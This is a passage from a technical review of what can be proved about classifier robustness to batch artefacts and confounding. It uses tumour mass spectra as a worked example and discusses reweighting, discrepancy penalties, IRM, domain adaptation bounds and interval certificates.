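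Images from a single class can be enough to find an artefact. With only labelled benign images, half of them with patches, ResNet50 still reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% on skin images. For tumour spectra, this would mean comparing spectra of one tumour type measured under different conditions, which also avoids confusing the artefact with the class. The Bremen and Trier data would allow this comparison between laboratories. They would only partly allow it for block preparation, because the two breast blocks or the two ovarian blocks could be compared, but a residue shared by both blocks of one type would be missed.

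## What can be guaranteed about performance on new batches

The experiments described so far each covered a few laboratories, scanners or artificial shortcuts. A theorem can cover every new batch of a certain kind, if its assumptions hold. Most useful theorems assume that confounding is incomplete, because under complete confounding no method can guarantee anything without outside knowledge.

### Two worlds with the same training data

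Suppose every breast tumour in the training data comes from one tissue block and every ovarian tumour from another. Two peaks, P and Q, have a height of 1 in every breast spectrum and 0 in every ovarian one. In World 1, P comes from a breast tumour protein and Q from a residue left in the breast block during preparation. In World 2, P comes from the residue and Q from the protein. The training data, including the block labels, are the same in both worlds.

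Now a new block arrives in which the residue and the tumour type no longer go together:

| New sample | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tumour without residue | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 |
| Ovarian tumour with residue | P = 0, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 0 |

A spectrum with P = 1 and Q = 0 comes from a breast tumour in World 1 and an ovarian tumour in World 2. A training algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier, and whichever label the classifier gives this spectrum is wrong in one world. If the two kinds of sample are equally common, the classifier's accuracies in the two worlds add up to 100%. A larger network or more spectra from the same blocks would not change this.

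Any success under complete confounding therefore depends on an assumption from outside the data. Sparsity is one such assumption, but it doesn't help to choose between two isolated peaks. If Q were a raised baseline, a sparsity penalty would usually make the classifier rely on P. That choice is right if broad differences come from instruments, but wrong if the tumours differ slightly in many proteins. A rationale mask works if someone knows the mass of the residue.

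Repeated measurements can reveal the artefact directly. If a laboratory puts more tissue from the same tumours into a new block, the protein peak stays and the residue peak changes. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* uses identical reference samples in this way for measurements of gene activity. In those measurements, the effects of batch and biology cannot be separated if the batches contain different biological groups.

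A statistical model is non-identifiable when two different sets of parameters predict exactly the same data. Song, Chan and Wei (2020), in *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction*, point out that complete confounding makes a model non-identifiable, and prove that a design can avoid this without being fully balanced. Their model describes gene activity in single cells whose types are unknown. Two batches are linked if they share at least two cell types. If these links connect all the batches, directly or indirectly, the data determine both the batch effects and the differences between cell types, under mild conditions on the genes. The four tissue blocks in the tumour study would have no links, since each holds one tumour type. The proof also covers only how to separate effects within measured batches, so it does not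 bound a classifier's accuracy on a new batch.

Partial confounding can cause the same problem if nobody records the batches. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two features that each predict the label imperfectly. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1, feature 1 (signal) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
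| World 1, feature 2 (shortcut) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World 2, feature 1 (shortcut) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World 2, feature 2 (signal) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical in the two worlds, including how often both features are correct (63.75%). We can tell the worlds apart using the batch labels, because only the shortcut's agreement varies between batches. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data always allow such an alternative explanation.

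They also built both worlds from coloured digits. In the first, digit shape was the signal and colour was the shortcut, and in the second the roles were reversed. A method that infers the batches from a trained network's behaviour scored 67.2% on new data in the first world and 17.8% in the second. A method that used the true batch labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%. However, batch labels help only if the shortcut's link to the class label varies between the recorded batches. For example, the batch labels "Bremen" and "Trier" would not expose a residue in the breast blocks.

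### Weights and a discrepancy penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove a guarantee for partial confounding with two recorded batches. They start from a causal graph, which uses arrows to show what affects what. Applied to the two laboratories, it is:

tumour type → tumour proteins → spectrum ← laboratory

A dashed line also joins tumour type and laboratory to show that they are correlated although neither causes the other, as when a nearby hospital specialises in breast cancer. The tumour type affects the spectrum only through the proteins, and the spectrum must contain enough information to recover the relevant protein levels exactly. Exact recovery could fail if a noisy detector hides a weak peak.

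The proof also requires overlap: every combination of class and batch must occur in the training data. The partly confounded table meets this condition, but the completely confounded one does not. Overlap is easiest to arrange before measuring the samples, and *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* covers this stage.

The method then gives each training example a weight:

weight = (share of its class × share of its batch) / share of its class and batch together

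In the partly confounded table, each class and each laboratory makes up half of the data, so each cell would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the tumours if there were no link:

| Cell | Tumours | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast, laboratory A | 80 | 40% | 0.625 | 50 |
| Ovarian, laboratory A | 20 | 10% | 2.5 | 50 |
| Breast, laboratory B | 20 | 10% | 2.5 | 50 |
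| Ovarian, laboratory B | 80 | 40% | 0.625 | 50 |

The weighted data imitate an unconfounded population, but they are noisier than 200 truly balanced tumours. By a standard formula, (Σ weights)² / Σ weights², they are worth about 128. To reduce this noise, Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy between the two laboratories' embeddings, calculated with the same weights:

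total = weighted loss + α × discrepancy²

For the proof, the discrepancy is the largest difference between the laboratories' averages that any function from a chosen set can show. If it is at most τ in the unconfounded population, then

loss on new data < loss on unconfounded data + 2τ

For example, if the unconfounded loss is 0.45 and τ is 0.05, the loss stays below 0.55 even if laboratory A later receives only ovarian tumours.

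The bound comes from considering each class separately. If the average loss on breast tumours is the same in both laboratories, moving them from one laboratory to the other doesn't change the overall loss. If the discrepancy is at most τ, the average losses are close enough that moving breast tumours raises the overall loss by less than τ. The same limit applies to ovarian tumours, so the total increase is less than 2τ.

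This bound requires the embedding to determine the label exactly. In the worked example, breast and ovarian tumours overlap in x, so the theorem does not apply, even though the rule based on x alone keeps its 69% accuracy whatever the link. The set of functions must also include the loss and its product with the label.

τ also refers to the whole population, and the discrepancy on the training set is usually too low because the network was trained to reduce it. Makar and colleagues therefore measure the discrepancy again on validation data, discard models for which it differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. With only 20 tumours in a cell, a model with a real discrepancy could easily pass this test.

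For linear classifiers, they also show that the penalty limits the use of the artefact. The weight along the direction in which the two laboratories' average spectra differ can be at most τ divided by the length of that difference, so the limit is tighter for larger artefacts. For the earlier baseline shift of length 10, τ = 0.05 limits the weight to 0.005.

The method was tested on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. On test images where sex did not predict pneumonia, AUROC was 0.75 with the weights and the penalty, 0.69 with the weights alone, 0.70 with the penalty alone and 0.62 with neither. Both the weights and the penalty helped, but the test images came from the same collection and the same two groups as the training images.

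The guarantee covers the training laboratories under any new link between laboratory and tumour type, even if the classifier is not told which laboratory produced a new spectrum. It does not cover a third laboratory, whose instrument may change spectra in ways that neither training instrument did. It also does not cover drift in a familiar instrument, a hospital with more advanced tumours, a change in class frequencies or a batch variable that nobody recorded. The Bremen and Trier test falls outside the guarantee both because each network was trained on data from only one laboratory and because no tissue block held both tumour types.

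### Independence within each class

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result without using a causal graph or requiring the embedding to determine the label. If a classifier's output is independent of the batch within each class, its average loss is the same however batch and label are linked. As in the previous theorem, the class frequencies and the way each batch affects the measurements must stay the same.

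Real classifiers satisfy this condition only approximately, so Yi and colleagues measure how far a classifier departs from it with what they call conditional spurious variation. For each class, they take the largest difference in average loss between two batches, and then average these differences over the classes. The loss on new data differs from the training loss by at most this variation plus the usual gap between training and test loss on data from the same distribution.

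In the worked example, with the error rate as the loss, the best training rule is wrong on 0.3% of aligned cases and 95.5% of misaligned cases. Within each class, one laboratory supplies the aligned cases and the other the misaligned ones, so the rule's variation between laboratories is 95.2 points. Its training error is about 10%, so the bound allows any error up to 100% on new data. The true worst case is 95.5%. The rule that uses x alone is wrong on 31% of cases in every cell, so its variation is zero and its error stays at 31% under any link between laboratory and class.

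Estimating the variation requires samples from every combination of class and batch, and the combination with the fewest samples limits the precision. For estimates made during training, the possible error also grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the formal guarantee is weak for large networks. Measuring the variation of a finished classifier on fresh samples avoids this dependence on the number of parameters.

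Yi and colleagues suggest that a generative model could supply samples for an empty cell, but the two-worlds argument applies to that model too. To produce a breast spectrum without the residue, the model would need outside information about which peak comes from the residue.

They also propose a penalty for unrecorded batches, based on the gap between the largest and smallest loss within each class. This gap is an upper limit on how much the average loss can vary between batches within a class, but it is hard to reduce because every class contains easy and difficult cases. On photographs labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training on balanced classes, 76.9% with this penalty, and 91.8% when training used the recorded gender.

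A change in class frequencies breaks the guarantee even if the output is independent of the batch within each class. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of breast tumours and 40% of ovarian tumours in every laboratory. With equal numbers of each, its overall error is 25%. At a laboratory where 10% of the tumours are breast tumours and the rest are ovarian, the overall error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37%.

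If the new class frequencies are known, weighting the classes to match them during training restores the guarantee. If they are unknown, Yi and colleagues show that weighting all classes equally minimises their worst-case bound. But with two classes, that bound equals the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The separate error rates are more informative because they limit the total error to at most 40%.

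### Matching a new laboratory without its labels

If a new laboratory can supply unlabelled spectra, training can match its embeddings to those of the old laboratory. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this has a cost when the class frequencies differ:

error in old + error in new ≥ ½ × (distance between class frequencies − distance between embeddings)²

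Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The inequality holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. If 80% of the samples in one laboratory are breast tumours and 20% in the other, the distance between class frequencies is 0.53. If the embeddings match perfectly, the errors add up to at least 0.14. If a distance of 0.2 remains between the embeddings, the minimum falls to about 0.05.

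For a perfect match, this bound is weaker than the earlier counting argument, which gave a minimum of 0.6 for the same laboratories. Unlike that argument, the bound also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the bound does not depend on the algorithm, so a better way of matching the embeddings cannot avoid it.

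Equal class frequencies do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which the old data lie evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the upper half, and the new data lie evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the lower half. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both sets perfectly. Adding 1 to the old values and subtracting 1 from the new ones makes the two sets match exactly, both lying evenly between 0 and 1, but class 1 is still in the upper half of the old data and the lower half of the new. Any classifier that is right about a value in one set is then wrong about the same value in the other, so its error rates on the two sets add up to 1.

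The error in the new laboratory also has a proven upper limit, which is the sum of the error in the old laboratory, a distance between the two distributions, and the disagreement between the best labelling rules in the two laboratories. Training can reduce the first two terms, but measuring the third requires labels from the new laboratory.

One experiment used gradient reversal to transfer digit recognition between collections with different digit frequencies. In four transfers, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for about ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the old collection kept rising. This fits the lower bound, but the collections also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of digit frequencies.

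### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims to learn an embedding for which the same last layer is the best one in every batch. It does not try to make the embedding's distribution the same across batches. In practice, training penalises the gradient of each batch's loss with respect to the last layer, because this gradient is zero when no small change to the layer would reduce that loss.

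Suppose the two laboratories in the worked example supply data for two years, and each year is a batch. The baseline b agrees with the tumour type in 80% of cases in the first year and 90% in the second. The best weight on x is 1 in both years, but the best weight on b is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first year and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single last layer is optimal in both years unless the embedding leaves out b, so IRM finds the biological rule.

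The result is very different if each laboratory is a batch, because the baseline is then constant within each batch. The shortcut rule x + 2.20 × b equals x + 2.20 in laboratory A and x − 2.20 in laboratory B. Each of these is the best rule for that laboratory's mix of tumours, so the shortcut rule satisfies IRM perfectly. The rule based on x alone fails because adding 2.20 in laboratory A or subtracting 2.20 in laboratory B would improve it. IRM therefore needs batches with the same class frequencies but different links between artefact and label.

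IRM may need many training batches, even when the batches are suitable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*) analyse data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies by batch. They prove that, when the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best rule based on the fixed features if there are more training batches than varying features. Otherwise, its best solution also uses varying features.

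An example with two batches and two artefacts shows why. Suppose a residue and a baseline have average values of 2 and 1 for breast tumours in the first batch, and 1 and 2 in the second. The averages for ovarian tumours have the opposite signs, and random variation is equal throughout. Each artefact's link to the label differs between the batches, but their sum averages 3 for breast tumours and −3 for ovarian tumours in both, so it looks like a stable signal. If both links reverse in a third batch, the sum predicts the wrong tumour type. Mass spectra can vary in baseline, calibration and many separate matrix ions, so two laboratories are far too few for this guarantee.

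For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the artefacts near the training batches and uses them everywhere else. When many features vary between batches, its IRM penalty is tiny and its predictions match the ideal classifier's on almost all the training data. On a sufficiently different batch, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier. If the links between artefacts and labels are also reversed strongly enough in that batch, the classifier is wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would produce it.

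Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, find that even in very simple tasks, the practical version of IRM can miss stable relations that the full version would find, and can then do worse on new batches than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to random variation in the sample. But IRM does not always fail. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, IRM used the true batch labels and coped with both worlds.

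### What has been proved about relevance penalties

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyse training that restricts a classifier's relevance maps or gradients. Such a restriction rules out some classifiers, so fewer labelled examples are needed to choose among the rest. Leaving out some small corrections, their bound is

error ≤ error of the best allowed classifier + 2 × complexity + 2 × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

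The bound holds with probability 1 − δ after training on n labelled examples. The complexity term measures how well the allowed classifiers can fit random labels. Restricting the set of classifiers further lowers this term but may exclude the best classifier, which raises the first term.

If a linear classifier's inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, requiring its gradient to lie within about 17° of a known direction lowers the upper bound on the complexity term to about 30% of its usual value. Roughly one-eleventh as many labelled examples are then enough to reach the same bound as without the restriction.

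This bound covers error on new samples from the same distribution as the training data. Applied to DRR, it could explain why sparse maps reduce the fitting of noise, but not why they should help in a new laboratory. Pukdee and colleagues note that some experiments had suggested better performance in changed conditions, but that no theoretical analysis explained it.

None of these theorems links a sparse relevance map to accuracy in a new laboratory. No theorem could establish that link from sparsity alone, because in the two worlds the classifiers that use P and Q have equally sparse maps. A proof would need another assumption about the artefacts, for example that using them is always penalised more than using the tumour signal. An isolated matrix ion would violate that assumption.

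Perturbing masked inputs has firmer theoretical support. Heo and colleagues bound how much the output of a smooth regression model with one relevant and one masked feature can change when only the masked feature changes. The bound is proportional to the largest distance, along the masked feature, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model does well. If training succeeds for every value of the masked feature, this distance is zero, so the output cannot change with the masked feature.

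Interval bounds can certify the prediction for an individual spectrum. In the tiny network, the breast logit stayed between 2 and 16 over the whole range of masked backgrounds. If the ovarian logit cannot exceed 1 over the same range, no background in that range can change the answer from breast to ovarian. The calculation does not need the correct label, so it also works for a new patient.

Such certificates can cover an unseen instrument under a strong assumption. Suppose a classifier gives correct, certified answers for 85% of test spectra when each masked input can change by up to κ. If the new instrument measures similar tumours and alters only the masked inputs, each by at most κ, accuracy there will be at least 85%, apart from sampling error. But a raised baseline usually also lifts the tumour peak, which is not masked. If the certificate must allow for changes to the peak too, the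 permitted changes may be large enough to erase the tumour signal, and then no useful certificate is possible. A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same under the permitted changes, so a wrong answer can be certified.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses interval bounds to certify the gradient map instead of the prediction. The method passes intervals forwards and backwards through the network to bound how much the map can change when the inputs or parameters change slightly. This protects against manipulation of the map, but a map that consistently highlights an artefact would still be certified.

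Attribution maps are also a poor basis for guarantees about a finished network. Pukdee and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, common attribution methods do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. For example, the curved rule from the discussion of rationale masks has the same gradients at the training points as the rule that uses x alone, but its answers depend on the laboratory.

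### Guarantees by method

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Example of an uncovered case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any method without outside knowledge | Complete confounding | None | Any sample that separates artefact from label |
| Weights and discrepancy penalty (Makar and colleagues) | Every class occurs in both batches; the embedding determines the label; class frequencies stay the same | Loss rises by less than 2τ above the unconfounded loss under any new link | A third laboratory |
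| Independence within each class (Yi and colleagues) | Class frequencies and batch effects stay the same | Average loss is the same under any new link | A hospital with a different mix of tumours |
| Matching unlabelled data (Zhao and colleagues) | The embeddings match and the same labelling rule suits both laboratories | Error in the new laboratory is close to error in the old one | Matching that swaps the classes |
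| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Features combine linearly; more training batches than varying features; class frequencies stay the same | The classifier ignores the varying features | A nonlinear network on an unfamiliar instrument |
| Restricted relevance maps (Pukdee and colleagues) | A good classifier satisfies the restriction | Fewer labelled examples needed for data like the training data | Any batch unlike the training data |
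| DRR | Using artefacts incurs a larger penalty than using the signal | None proved for new batches | A matrix ion with an isolated peak |
| Interval bounds on masked inputs (Heo and colleagues) | The artefact changes only masked inputs, within the stated range | Certified answers do not change | A baseline that also raises the tumour peak |
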